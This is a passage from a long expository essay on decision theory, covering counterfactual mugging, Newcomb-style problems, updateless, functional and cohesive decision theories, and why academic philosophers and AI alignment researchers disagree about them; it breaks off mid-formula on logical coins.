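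Suppose the first piece is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking any one piece gives her a little more apple, whatever she does about the others, and can't by itself turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. If she is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have got 0 by refusing every piece. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because when the next piece arrives she will again do better by taking it.

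If Eve could bind herself irrevocably to stopping after a million pieces, she would stay in the Garden and eat nearly all of the apple. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They would presumably say the same of an agent that could not commit before the toss and refuses to pay Omega after tails.

One reason for unease is that decision theorists usually treat a predictable, avoidable loss as a sign of bad preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with, and most decision theorists consider that irrational. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* argues that agents in Eve's position are open to the same kind of exploitation, even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

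### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the defence because it says only that Eve would be all right in a different situation, one with extra options, which doesn't help us judge a theory's advice in this one. He compares it with a defence of CDT in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, will be waiting in whichever city she expects him to choose. Whichever city a CDT agent chooses, it then wishes it had chosen the other. Some philosophers reply that the man could let a coin decide. If Death can't predict the coin, his chance of survival rises from almost nothing to 50%, but he then faces a much easier problem.

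Meacham grants that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. So he constructs one that avoids it, by telling agents to do what they *would have* bound themselves to do. He calls it cohesive decision theory. The agent ranks "comprehensive strategies", each of which assigns an act to every decision problem it could face. The score of a strategy *S* is

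CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*)

Here *w* is a possible world, *iu*(*w*) is the utility the agent initially gave that world, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is the initial probability of *w* on the supposition that the agent follows *S*. Meacham deliberately allows the supposition to be read either causally or evidentially. The agent performs the act that the highest-scoring strategy assigns to the present problem. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, this agent needs no foresight, willpower or earlier promise.

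Meacham published this the year after Dai's proposal, in *Philosophical Studies*, and it is very close to updateless decision theory:

| | Cohesive decision theory | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | Strategies that assign an act to each set of credences, utilities and options | Policies that assign an action to each observation |
| Probabilities | Initial credences | The prior |
| Values | Initial utilities, or current ones in a second version | One utility function over whole histories |
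| Link from policy to outcome | Causal or evidential, left open | Whatever follows from the agent's program giving a certain output |

The difference in the first row hardly matters here. An agent that sees tails becomes certain of tails, so a strategy that depends on its credences can depend on how the coin landed. As in UDT, what the agent has learned still determines which entry it looks up.

The second row matters more because "initial credences" could mean either the probabilities the agent actually started with or "ur-priors", the probabilities it ought to have if it had no evidence. Meacham finds the first reading arbitrary and prefers the second. Suppose someone builds an agent that knows from the start that Omega's coin fell tails. Paying is a pure loss by the probabilities the agent started with, but it is worth $4,950 by its ur-priors, in which the coin is still fair. A UDT agent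 would refuse to pay if its designer had already written the result into its prior.

In the third row, Meacham's first version would require an agent to act on values it no longer has. He describes someone who at first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and later cares only about money. If she ranks strategies by her initial utilities, she must keep promoting happiness. His second version avoids this by using her current utilities and her present best guess about her initial credences.

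Whether the agent pays at all depends on the fourth row. On the evidential reading, the agent pays because following a paying strategy is strong evidence that Omega would predict payment. On the causal reading, the strategy must be in place early enough to affect the prediction. The agent then pays if *z*, the initial probability that the strategy is in place early enough, is above about 1%. The calculation is like the one for the CDT designer who didn't know whether Omega would read the code. Greene finds that the corresponding threshold for Newcomb's problem is about 0.1%, but doubts that *z* has any definite value. For example, if the prediction takes place at noon on 1 July 2017, an agent stripped of all its evidence has to say how likely it is to be living before that moment.

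The evidential reading also has a problem, which Greene illustrates with a medical case of the kind described earlier, in which one condition causes both smoking and lung cancer. Susan enjoys smoking, but a strategy of never smoking is evidence that she lacks the condition. The evidential version therefore recommends that she abstain, so she loses the pleasure and prevents nothing. Cohesive decision theory can dependably recommend paying Omega or it can let Susan smoke, but neither reading clearly gives both results. Greene suggests that FDT might solve the problem, since it doesn't need to locate the agent in time.

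Readers often asked Meacham why it would be reasonable for people to act on probabilities they have since revised. He replied that the complaint is circular if "reasonable" means whatever standard theory recommends, and that we should judge his theory, like any other, by whether its advice in particular cases seems right. This is fair, but it means that cohesive decision theory can't settle whether to pay Omega, because someone who finds paying plainly foolish can count that case against the theory. Meacham acknowledges that his theory has counterintuitive results, such as the advice of its evidential versions to take only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, and he allows that some form of standard theory may still be the most plausible.

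### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The taunt that one-boxers direct at CDT agents, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", lies behind all these proposals. The standard reply from CDT's defenders, which Meacham takes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is that if a good predictor rewards people who are about to act irrationally, irrational people will get rich. The one-boxer turned down an extra thousand dollars when a million was already waiting, while the two-boxer took the thousand, which was all that was available.

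Meacham thinks this shows only that CDT is consistent. An EDT agent will deny that an act can be irrational if people who perform it are predictably rewarded. A better defence is to find cases in which EDT agents also end up poor. The transparent Newcomb problem is one, and Arntzenius devised another about baseball. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win your bet.

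An EDT agent told "you will win" prefers the bet that wins $2, and one told "you will lose" prefers the bet that loses only $1. It backs the Red Sox either way and expects to lose $7 over ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and expects to gain $7. So the taunt gives no overall reason to prefer EDT to CDT. It could still favour a third theory, because an agent that chose its betting strategy before hearing the predictor would also back the Yankees, and would leave the transparent Newcomb problem with the million.

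Greene calls theories built on this hope "success-first". In his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), he had already identified the assumption he wanted to question, that an agent must privilege the moment of decision. His later paper proposes testing decision theories as a pharmacist tests drugs, by varying one thing and holding the rest steady. The trial is a thought experiment in which the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and nobody rewards or punishes them merely for the theory they hold.

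CDT and its rivals then differ over what to vary. If we vary the *act* in Newcomb's problem and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If we vary the *theory* the agent follows, the predictions change with it, and agents whose theory recommends one box usually get the million. Greene thinks varying the theory is the right test of rationality, because it would be odd if being rational were a handicap. He also corrects the standard answer to the "Why ain'cha rich?" taunt, which is that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people for being about to take one box, and whether that is irrational is what is in dispute. He thinks someone who judges acts by their effects should simply accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer.

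The trial is harder to design for counterfactual mugging. If we vary the decision theory and toss a new coin for each agent, payers average $4,950 and refusers get nothing. But a careful experimenter holds fixed whatever the treatment can't affect, and no decision theory affects the coin. If every coin lands tails, as the agent knows its own coin did, payers lose $100 and refusers lose nothing. The transparent Newcomb problem doesn't have this ambiguity, because the predictor fills the boxes in response to the theory, so the experimenter can't hold their contents fixed.

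In Susan's case, Greene lets the condition that causes cancer occur at its natural rate across the trial, which suggests tossing the coin afresh in Omega's case. But Susan doesn't know whether she has the condition, whereas Omega's victim knows how the coin landed. Greene's published rules therefore favour paying only if one adds that the agent's knowledge of the toss shouldn't count, which a critic of paying denies.

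Greene also sets aside problems in which the prediction came before the agent existed. He says a trial of such a problem would measure the success of an "agent generator" and provide little evidence about whether the agents it produces are rational. An AI's designer is an agent generator in this sense, so a designer would want to run the trial that Greene sets aside.

### Following the policy you would have wanted

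In a 2021 essay on whether one can control the past, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith leans towards the updateless side, with misgivings. A version of the clone dilemma convinces him that CDT is wrong. Two identical, deterministic AI systems are in separate rooms, and each can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself. Each cares only about its own money. Carlsmith thinks taking the $1,000 would be crazy, because the other AI will do the same. If one AI writes a message on its whiteboard, the same words appear on the other's, and he is willing to call this a kind of control even though no signal passes between them.

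EDT agrees about the twins, but Carlsmith thinks it fails in a case from Yudkowsky and Soares called XOR blackmail. Termites would do $1 million of damage to your house. An accurate predictor who knows whether you have them sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if you either have termites or will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that it has no termites. Yet people who pay get termites as often as anyone else. If the predictor is perfect and a fraction *t* of houses have termites, a policy of paying costs (1 − *t*) × $1,000 more on average than a policy of refusing.

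Carlsmith gets the answers he wants about both the twins and the termites by asking which policy you would have wanted to commit to. He would also pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case. If he were stranded in the desert, he would gladly strap on a bomb that would blow off his arm unless he paid. He thinks it would be simpler to learn to keep a commitment without the bomb.

Carlsmith takes Guaranteed Payoffs seriously but doesn't think it decisive. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who can see inside the opaque box will tell you that taking both boxes leaves you richer, whatever she sees, because she is in the position that Guaranteed Payoffs describes. Someone who ignores her and takes one box already has some sympathy with agents that turn down a certain gain. But Carlsmith does feel the force of the principle in a case where aliens invade even though you have threatened to blow up the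 world if they do. Committing to the threat may have been wise, but carrying it out only destroys everything.

He suspects that the dispute is partly about words, and he doubts that much depends on whether we call the payment "rational". But he also sees why a two-boxer isn't persuaded by the advantages of changing oneself. If Omega paid people millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio, the belief might be worth acquiring, but it would still be false.

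Carlsmith's main worry is that the advice to follow the policy you would have wanted leaves open when you would have wanted it. You could go back to the moment before Omega spoke, to your childhood, or to an imagined state before you knew anything, and each might favour a different policy. His own version of counterfactual mugging makes the question harder. Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, and the stakes are a $1,000 payment and a possible $1 million reward. If you treat the digit as equally likely to be odd or even, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,500. But to pay after working out the digit, you have to reason as though you didn't know a piece of arithmetic, and Carlsmith isn't sure where that would stop.

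## Why do academic decision theorists and alignment researchers disagree?

Most of the evidence that the two groups disagree comes from polls on Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, two-boxing led by ten points overall and by 61% to 26% among specialists in decision theory, though only about thirty specialists answered. In the 2020 survey, 39% of all respondents favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. One-boxers far outnumber two-boxers in LessWrong's polls of its readers. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory for AI, has gathered many such polls, in which people without philosophical training tend to favour one box.

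These figures are only indirect evidence about who would pay Omega. An EDT agent takes one box but refuses to pay after tails, so a one-boxer may or may not pay. Nearly all two-boxers should refuse, since someone who won't give up $1,000 because of a past prediction is unlikely to give up $100 because of a prediction that would have mattered only on heads. The share of one-boxers is therefore a rough upper limit on the share who would pay. Among the 2009 specialists, that limit was about a quarter, leaving aside those who gave another answer.

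Support for FDT would be a closer measure, but only informal counts exist. In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog first wrote that the theory had one academic adherent, the philosopher Ben Levinstein. He corrected the number to zero when he learned that Levinstein doesn't accept FDT. The following month, someone who claimed to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist replied with *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* and volunteered to be counted. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay said that many researchers at AI companies and at institutes outside universities accept some form of FDT. The exact numbers are unknown, but nobody in these exchanges disputes that academic decision theorists lean against FDT and these other researchers lean towards it.

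### Criterion or procedure?

In a 2019 exchange with Rob Bensinger, Ben Garfinkel blamed much of the dispute on an ambiguity in the phrase "decision theory". Philosophers generally use it for a *criterion of rightness*, a claim about what makes a decision rational. Alignment researchers more often use it for a *decision procedure*, the process an agent follows to make decisions. As a criterion, CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it can be expected to cause the largest increase in value. As a procedure, CDT is an algorithm that estimates the effects of each act and picks the best one.

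MacAskill draws the same distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and illustrates it with chess. The standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

Someone who accepts CDT as a criterion can therefore call it irrational to pay Omega after tails and, without contradiction, build a machine that pays if Omega is going to read its code. Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT but didn't want anyone to build AI systems that always act on it. As far as he knew, neither did the few other CDT supporters he could think of.

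MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly looking for the best procedure without saying so. They argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. MacAskill replies that what he would want for his daughter depends on the situation. If a long-dead predictor had filled some boxes, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in them, but CDT if he knew and she didn't. He also thinks the best procedure for a real brain or a real AI would be a messy collection of shortcuts, because nobody could constantly do the calculations that any of these theories requires. In his view, FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, so it is odd to compare them as rivals.

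His own proposal is *global expected utility theory*, in which the right act, character, rule, procedure or anything else one can evaluate is the one that maximises expected utility. Global CDT is the version that understands expected utility causally. Under Global CDT, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Being that sort of person is right if, for example, other people can tell what sort of person you are, or if your past cooperation affects whether anyone offers you the chance to cooperate again.

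Global CDT captures much of what attracts people to FDT, but it doesn't recommend paying in Nesov's case. Before the toss, it favours a disposition to pay. After tails, if no similar game lies ahead, the disposition is as bad as the act, because it will only cause the loss of $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* makes this objection about a deterministic coin, arguing that heads could never have happened, so a theory that updates on tails gives heads no weight, even when it evaluates dispositions instead of acts. Global CDT gives no reason to pay to someone who never thought about such games beforehand.

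Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the two groups have little real disagreement. He believes most causal decision theorists would agree that, if they could, they should stop doing what they call right and become the kind of person it is best to be. He thinks the remaining differences are about how to use words such as "right" and which questions are interesting. Christiano also thinks updateless theories are clearly better suited to building AI than CDT or EDT.

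Bensinger argued that the two groups are answering the same question, because what makes a decision good is the same for an AI and a brain, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. He said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) care mainly about criteria for good decisions, and that they write out algorithms to show what a criterion implies, as academics also do. For example, the philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius proposed step-by-step procedures for Death in Damascus, a case where CDT has no clear answer.

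Bensinger added that MIRI's researchers took up the subject because the strange advice CDT and EDT give suggested that people were missing something basic about how decisions work. Fear that somebody would build CDT into an AI, he said, was never their main reason. He also pointed out that Wei Dai and others make claims about how humans should decide. If people could copy their minds into computers, a supporter of CDT might face a real prisoner's dilemma against her own copy, and she and Dai would disagree about what to do.

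The record supports Bensinger on this point. Yudkowsky and Soares subtitled their paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality", which makes a claim about a subject philosophers study. Garfinkel accepted that someone might hold a rival criterion, on which an act is rational only if the procedure with the most expected value over an agent's lifetime would have chosen it. He agreed that this would be an interesting departure from mainstream opinion and that academics should care whether it is true. He only doubted that it made much difference to what anyone should build.

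The distinction between criterion and procedure thus explains why a philosopher can call paying irrational and still want a machine that pays. It doesn't settle what to build when Omega forecast the design before the designer started work, or when the designer already knows that the coin landed tails, because designers who accept rival criteria would then choose differently. Even outside these cases, people who accept CDT don't all want the same machine. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about others. He doesn't mind that it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because he thinks such situations practically never arise. His disagreement with CDT supporters who want a machine that pays is about how common predictors are, which evidence could settle.

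### Which principle should give way?

Garfinkel and Bensinger also disagreed about two principles that are hard to accept together. Garfinkel's "Don't Make Things Worse", which is close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs, rules out as irrational any decision that will definitely make things worse. Under "No Self-Effacement", a criterion isn't correct if agents shouldn't make decisions by applying it directly.

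In counterfactual mugging, Don't Make Things Worse conflicts with the principle that agents should adopt the procedure with the highest expected value. Don't Make Things Worse requires an agent to refuse to pay after tails. Before the toss, a procedure that refuses has an expected value of $0, and one that pays has an expected value of $4,950. A criterion that includes both principles therefore recommends a procedure that violates Don't Make Things Worse. Forbidding agents to adopt any procedure that will ever make things worse would avoid the conflict, but it would also require a designer to build an agent that refuses even when Omega was going to read its code, which neither Garfinkel nor Bensinger wanted.

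Bensinger's main complaint about CDT was that it gets agents less utility, and he called its failure to endorse itself a secondary issue. Garfinkel replied that getting less utility is only a reason for agents not to *run* CDT. To conclude that CDT is false as a criterion, one also has to assume No Self-Effacement, and he thought the case for that was weak. Many philosophers think utilitarianism is self-effacing, because working out how much happiness each act will produce takes time and effort and other people react badly to those who reason that way, but few of them think this refutes utilitarianism.

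Bensinger then used Don't Make Things Worse to argue against CDT. An agent that follows CDT will, if it can, replace its procedure with Son-of-CDT, which sometimes makes choices that definitely make things worse. He argued that CDT then loses the feature that made it attractive, and he saw no reason not to adopt UDT instead. Another participant added that people's dislike of making things worse probably isn't precise enough to apply to criteria but not to procedures. If so, it should count at least a little against a criterion that recommends a procedure that sometimes makes things worse.

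Garfinkel answered that he found it very plausible that making things worse isn't rational, but felt hardly any pull towards the claim that it isn't rational to commit to a policy that will sometimes make things worse. An everyday example gives his view some support. Suppose a homeowner agrees to pay for her fire insurance at the end of the year, and only if her house hasn't burned down. The agreement is sensible, even though paying the bill when it arrives gets her nothing more. Most people think she should pay, but their reason could be honesty or the law, and neither applies to paying Omega.

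The same participant asked whether anything was left to argue about, since both sides agreed that refusing avoids a certain loss and that paying is the better general policy. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can have every feature people would like, and perhaps there is likewise no single correct criterion of rational choice. Garfinkel thought it more natural to conclude that the correct criterion lacks one of the features people want. Similarly, someone who decides that evil is incompatible with an all-knowing, all-powerful and all-good God may still believe in God but stop believing that God is all-good. But Garfinkel allowed that there might be no correct criterion. In that case, he said, alignment researchers would have even less reason to read the academic literature, because it would be about a question with no answer.

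Bensinger asked what could make Don't Make Things Worse correct. People can check a claim about carbon atoms against the world and a claim about chess against the rules of the game. If the principle only describes something humans value, he doubted they value it enough to give up much else for it. If it is supposed to be useful, he thought UDT was more useful. Garfinkel had no further argument and said the matter seemed to depend on intuition.

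The intuition that favors Bensinger is weaker in counterfactual mugging than in Newcomb's problem, which he used to bring it out. In his version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes wins you $100, while taking one box wins you $100,000 and saves your child's life. Taking both boxes then looks absurd, because parents who take one box go home with their children. If we raise the stakes the same way in counterfactual mugging, the child would have been saved only if the coin had landed heads. A parent who hears "tails" will lose the child whether or not she pays. The higher stakes make it more important that she was disposed to pay before the toss, but she still gains nothing by paying now. Someone can therefore share Bensinger's reaction to Newcomb's problem and side with Garfinkel on counterfactual mugging.

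### A free chooser or a running program?

Bensinger traced the appeal of CDT to a feeling of freedom. Someone facing two transparent boxes feels she can still do anything, and that by taking both she is getting away with something. Some philosophers think this kind of freedom is essential to decision theory. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues that the theory has its intended meaning only if the people it describes can choose freely between alternative possibilities.

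Bensinger prefers to think of a decider as a system that follows rules inside a larger deterministic system. Suppose a predictor is wrong 1% of the time. A rule of always taking one box then brings $1 million in 99% of cases and nothing in the rest. Someone who thinks of her own brain as running that rule sees an empty box as bad luck, one of the rule's expected failures. Bensinger compares her to the designer of a factory robot that works well enough in 99% of cases to make up for its failures in the others. He thought it was no coincidence that people with a background in computer science had found this way of thinking easier. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI at the time, similarly guessed that academics put less weight than he did on which theory would lead to good outcomes if someone built an agent that used it.

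Garfinkel asked whether determinism favours either side. If a payer could not have refused, it may make no sense to say that it should have, but then it also makes no sense to say that a refuser should have paid or that a designer should have built something else. Bensinger replied that this wasn't his argument, and that determinism doesn't stop people from choosing between the designs they might build. In his view, a determined decision is still a decision, because deliberating is the process that settles what happens. His objection was that CDT agents rely on outcomes the problem rules out. With a perfect predictor, nobody can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, yet a CDT agent uses that figure when it compares its options.

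An agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging does not make this mistake, because it expects to keep its $100 after tails and, under the rules of the game, it does.

A LessWrong user called dxu gave a related reply to Schwarz's blackmail case, and it faces the same difficulty. dxu argued that the person being blackmailed could be either real or merely hypothetical, and that whether they would pay determines which, because the blackmailer would almost certainly have left them alone if they would refuse. Schwarz answered under his own post that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

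dxu's reply doesn't apply to Omega, whatever its merits in the blackmail case. A policy of refusing to pay blackmailers makes blackmail rare, but a policy of refusing to pay Omega doesn't change how often the coin lands tails. An agent can therefore regard itself as a program, accept that copies and predictors run the same program, and still ask why it should care about the branch where the coin landed heads. EDT agents, for example, cooperate with their copies but refuse to pay after tails.

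Defenders of paying sometimes respond with a claim about the nature of other possibilities. *Decision theory and metaphysics* claims that the full version of LessWrong's decision theory makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, then argues that those commitments are true. One candidate commitment is that the possibilities an agent has ruled out are in some sense as real as its own world. A philosopher who rejects that idea loses one reason for paying, even if she readily thinks of herself as a program. This disagreement about what exists is closer to the root of the dispute than any disagreement about free will.

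### Did the papers fall short?

Philosophers have also complained about how alignment researchers present their theories. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves said in a podcast interview that it was unclear what functional, timeless and updateless decision theory were supposed to be, and that nobody had written them up with the precision and rigour usual in work on CDT and EDT. She wasn't sure whether they were genuine competitors to CDT and EDT or only intriguing ideas that might lead to a competitor.

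Yudkowsky and Soares put their paper on FDT online in October 2017, revised it in May 2018 and submitted a version to a philosophy journal. Schwarz refereed it. By his account, he recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He thought the paper made a significant point but did not meet his other three standards for publication: clear writing, correct placement in the literature and coherent arguments for its claims.

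His central complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares confused the question of what would happen if you took a single box with the question of what would happen if FDT recommended taking a single box. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the one that might have held the million is empty. In ordinary English, if you were to take it, you would get an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares say that you would get a million, which answers the question about what FDT recommends. The two questions are completely different in the blackmail case. Refusing looks good there because, if FDT recommended it, there would probably be no blackmail for anyone to refuse.

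Schwarz also asked why Yudkowsky and Soares wanted agents to suppose a mathematical falsehood, when an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", which is an ordinary possibility. Decision theorists often support a theory with a representation theorem, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from basic constraints on preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares said in their paper that they could adapt Joyce's theorem for CDT, but supposing a mathematical falsehood undermines that claim. Joyce's theorem requires an agent's probabilities to stay coherent under a supposition. An agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so its probabilities are no longer coherent.

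Schwarz also complained that the paper did not cite Gauthier or Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", both of which he thought FDT closely resembled. Shlegeris guessed that this complaint was completely fair. Bensinger admitted that the paper explained its context poorly, because its authors were AI researchers who knew the philosophical literature less well. He thought they belonged with the success-first theorists whom Greene describes.

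Better presentation did get FDT published. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) set out the theory and present new counterexamples to CDT and EDT that they say should be "uncontroversially fatal" to both. In one of them, the best act is causally dominated, meaning that another act would cause a better result whatever the state of the world. They also acknowledge that a full version of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar.

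Complaints about rigour help to explain why many academics ignored FDT, but most of those who understand updateless choice still reject it. If poor scholarship had been the main obstacle, publication in a leading journal should have won FDT some supporters. Six years later, Bentham's Bulldog could find none, and by his account even Levinstein isn't one. Meacham's cohesive decision theory is stronger evidence. It can recommend paying for much the same reason as UDT, and it didn't persuade the profession either, although a trained philosopher published it in an academic journal in 2010 and cited the relevant literature. Schwarz himself separated the quality of the FDT paper from whether he agreed with it. He said that he is rarely convinced by arguments in published papers, and that his disagreement with FDT was no reason to turn the paper down.

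### Does decision theory give advice at all?

In *The End of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson holds that decision theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides. Everyone discussed so far has assumed instead that it is meant to guide choices, or at least to judge whether they are rational. Weatherson thinks the description is useful because it helps to explain how real people behave, much as other idealisations do. He doesn't think we should imitate these ideal deciders, since much of what they do makes sense only because of how they differ from us.

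Weatherson uses decision theory only to predict and explain other people's decisions. This is a minority use of the theory but not an eccentric one. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, lists it alongside guiding one's own actions and assessing other people's decisions. Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theories identify which decisions are sensible but not how to program an AI. A commenter under his essay called this "tendentious" and accused him of trying to win the argument by definition.

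If Weatherson is right, a CDT agent's refusal to pay Omega shows only what one sort of idealised decider does, and is neither a point in favour of refusing nor an objection to CDT. A designer could still use CDT to predict how an AI will behave, to the extent that the AI resembles the ideal, but would need another reason to want that behaviour. It would still make sense to ask whether an unprepared person should hand over the $100, but decision theorists would have no special authority to answer.

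### Keeping faith with one's past self

In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposed a compromise. Everyone agrees that it is often useful to commit in advance. Under the proposal, you should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. You would then resist blackmail, pay the driver who rescues you from the desert, and pay Omega because you had committed to do so, without having to claim that these choices are rational. Philosophers could keep their theory of rational choice, while alignment researchers could study what the commitment covers.

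The reader who didn't want to give up the word "rational" was Wei, evidently Wei Dai. He objected that it is one of the words people use to say what someone should do, and he still hoped for an account on which we always do what is rational. The essay's author replied that one could instead say rationality has two sides, one concerning how acts are linked to outcomes, which CDT and EDT disagree about, and the other concerning whether to update. Dai wondered whether this made anything clearer or only easier to accept. He feared it might win people over in the short run but leave them more confused in the long run. The author doesn't regard the proposal as the final truth and thinks the metaphysical questions come back sooner or later.

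Commitment theory handles unforeseen games better than Global CDT does. Suppose a woman who has never thought about Omega makes the general commitment on Monday. On Friday, Omega tells her about a coin it tossed last year. She pays, because on Monday she didn't know how the coin had landed, so a policy of paying was still worth having given what she knew then.

If Omega studied her before Monday, however, her commitment came too late to cause a better prediction. Yudkowsky raised this objection to the proposal, saying that a CDT agent that makes the general commitment becomes Son-of-CDT, not FDT. The essay's answer is that hardly anyone needs to worry, because nobody has been predicting people accurately enough to tell someone who makes the commitment from someone who follows FDT. That is reasonable for humans but less reassuring for an AI system, since developers can keep earlier versions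 of it and run them as often as they like.

The truce also doesn't cover the person in Nesov's original case, who has made no commitment when Omega asks for the $100. She may become convinced then that a general commitment is a good idea. But if nobody will ever base a prediction on what she does today, she can keep the $100 and make the commitment afterwards.

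## What can an AI lose by refusing to update?

Paying Omega after tails is best under the prior, but a developer who wants an AI to pay still has to choose that prior. The choice matters more for an updateless agent than for an ordinary one, because an updateless agent keeps using its original prior however much it learns. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* describes such an agent as willing to pay a tax in this universe for a hypothetical benefit in one that doesn't exist. The tax is worthwhile on average if the prior was a good guide to which universes were likely, but otherwise the AI may be paying for nothing.

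### What a bad prior costs

No-mega gives $10,000 to exactly those who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an AI's prior assigns a 10% chance to meeting No-mega instead of Omega, but 60% of the predictors it might meet are No-megas.

| Policy | Value under the AI's prior | Value at the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | 0.9 × $4,950 = $4,455 | 0.4 × $4,950 = $1,980 |
| Refuse Omega | 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000 | 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000 |

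The AI pays and ends up, on average, $4,020 worse off per encounter than if it had refused. An agent that updates does better here, but only by luck, because it would refuse to pay Omega whatever the frequencies were.

Impostors can cause the same kind of loss. Suppose a fraction *h* of those who might approach the AI are honest Omegas, and the rest toss no coin, always ask for $100 and never give anything. A policy of paying is then worth *h* × $4,950 − (1 − *h*) × $100, which is positive if *h* is above about 2%. That leaves a lot of room for error, but a machine known to pay will attract impostors, so the share of honest Omegas could fall below 2% after the designer has fixed the prior.

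Evidence can correct many such mistakes, even in an updateless agent. Suppose the AI's prior gives some weight to No-megas being common, and the AI reads a reliable survey of predictors before it meets any. If each predictor predicts what the AI would do given the survey results it actually read, the best policy is to pay if the survey finds few No-megas and refuse if it finds many. As with Dai's urn, the agent's response to an observation affects its score only in histories where it observes it.

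Learning breaks down when the payoff in one possible world depends on what the agent does in another. In Abram Demski's Lizard World example, an AI's prior gives it equal chances of being on Earth and in a world run by lizards, who will reward it if it would have refused to pay Omega on Earth. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the best policy under this prior is to refuse. The AI will still refuse after establishing beyond doubt that it is on Earth, for the sake of a reward from lizards it knows don't exist. Making the lizards improbable may not help, because at one chance in a million, a reward worth $5 billion has the same effect.

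Wei Dai replied that ordinary agents, which update, have this problem too. Such an agent might expect God to reward it after death for never eating apples. Dai's remedy in both cases was a sensible prior. Demski agreed about the apples but thought updateless agents were worse off, because an updating agent can at least disregard the lizards once it sees that it is on Earth. Another reader suggested that for every world that rewards refusing there may be one that punishes it, so the two cancel. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

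The same structure could stop an AI from learning what people want. Suppose its designers think it equally likely that people ultimately value rainbows or puppies, and the AI will find out which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing. Making whichever one people value has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90, or 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. In this case, an updateless AI learns what people value and acts on it.

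Now suppose that each set of values applies to the other possible world as much as to its own. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours". Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100), or 100, because rainbows in both worlds count under the rainbow values. Matching what people want is still worth 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after it discovers that people want puppies.

The contributor cousin_it couldn't see why anyone would have nosy values. Demski answered that a utility function might value the results of certain computations, some of which could be models of other worlds. But his complaint was that a broad prior contains a great deal of nonsense that is hard to exclude without learning, so it didn't depend on nosy values being sensible.

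### Coins made of arithmetic

In Carlsmith's version of the game, Omega uses a logical coin, which is a mathematical fact the agent doesn't know. Suppose the stakes are Nesov's and the coin is the trillionth decimal digit of pi, with odd counting as tails. Omega announces that the digit is odd.

One can say that an ordinary coin might have landed the other way, but the digit of pi could not have been different. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so under a standard prior the digit was certain to be odd and a policy of paying loses $100. An agent that pays needs a prior that treats the digit as uncertain, and if it can compute the digit, it must keep using that prior afterward.

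For a person with a pencil, ignorance of the trillionth digit is a natural starting point. An AI might compute the digit moments after someone switches it on, and it is unclear why the moments before should have special authority. It is also unclear how far back to go. Let *r* be the prior probability that the digit is odd. Paying is the better policy when

(1 − *r*) × $10,000 > *r* × $100

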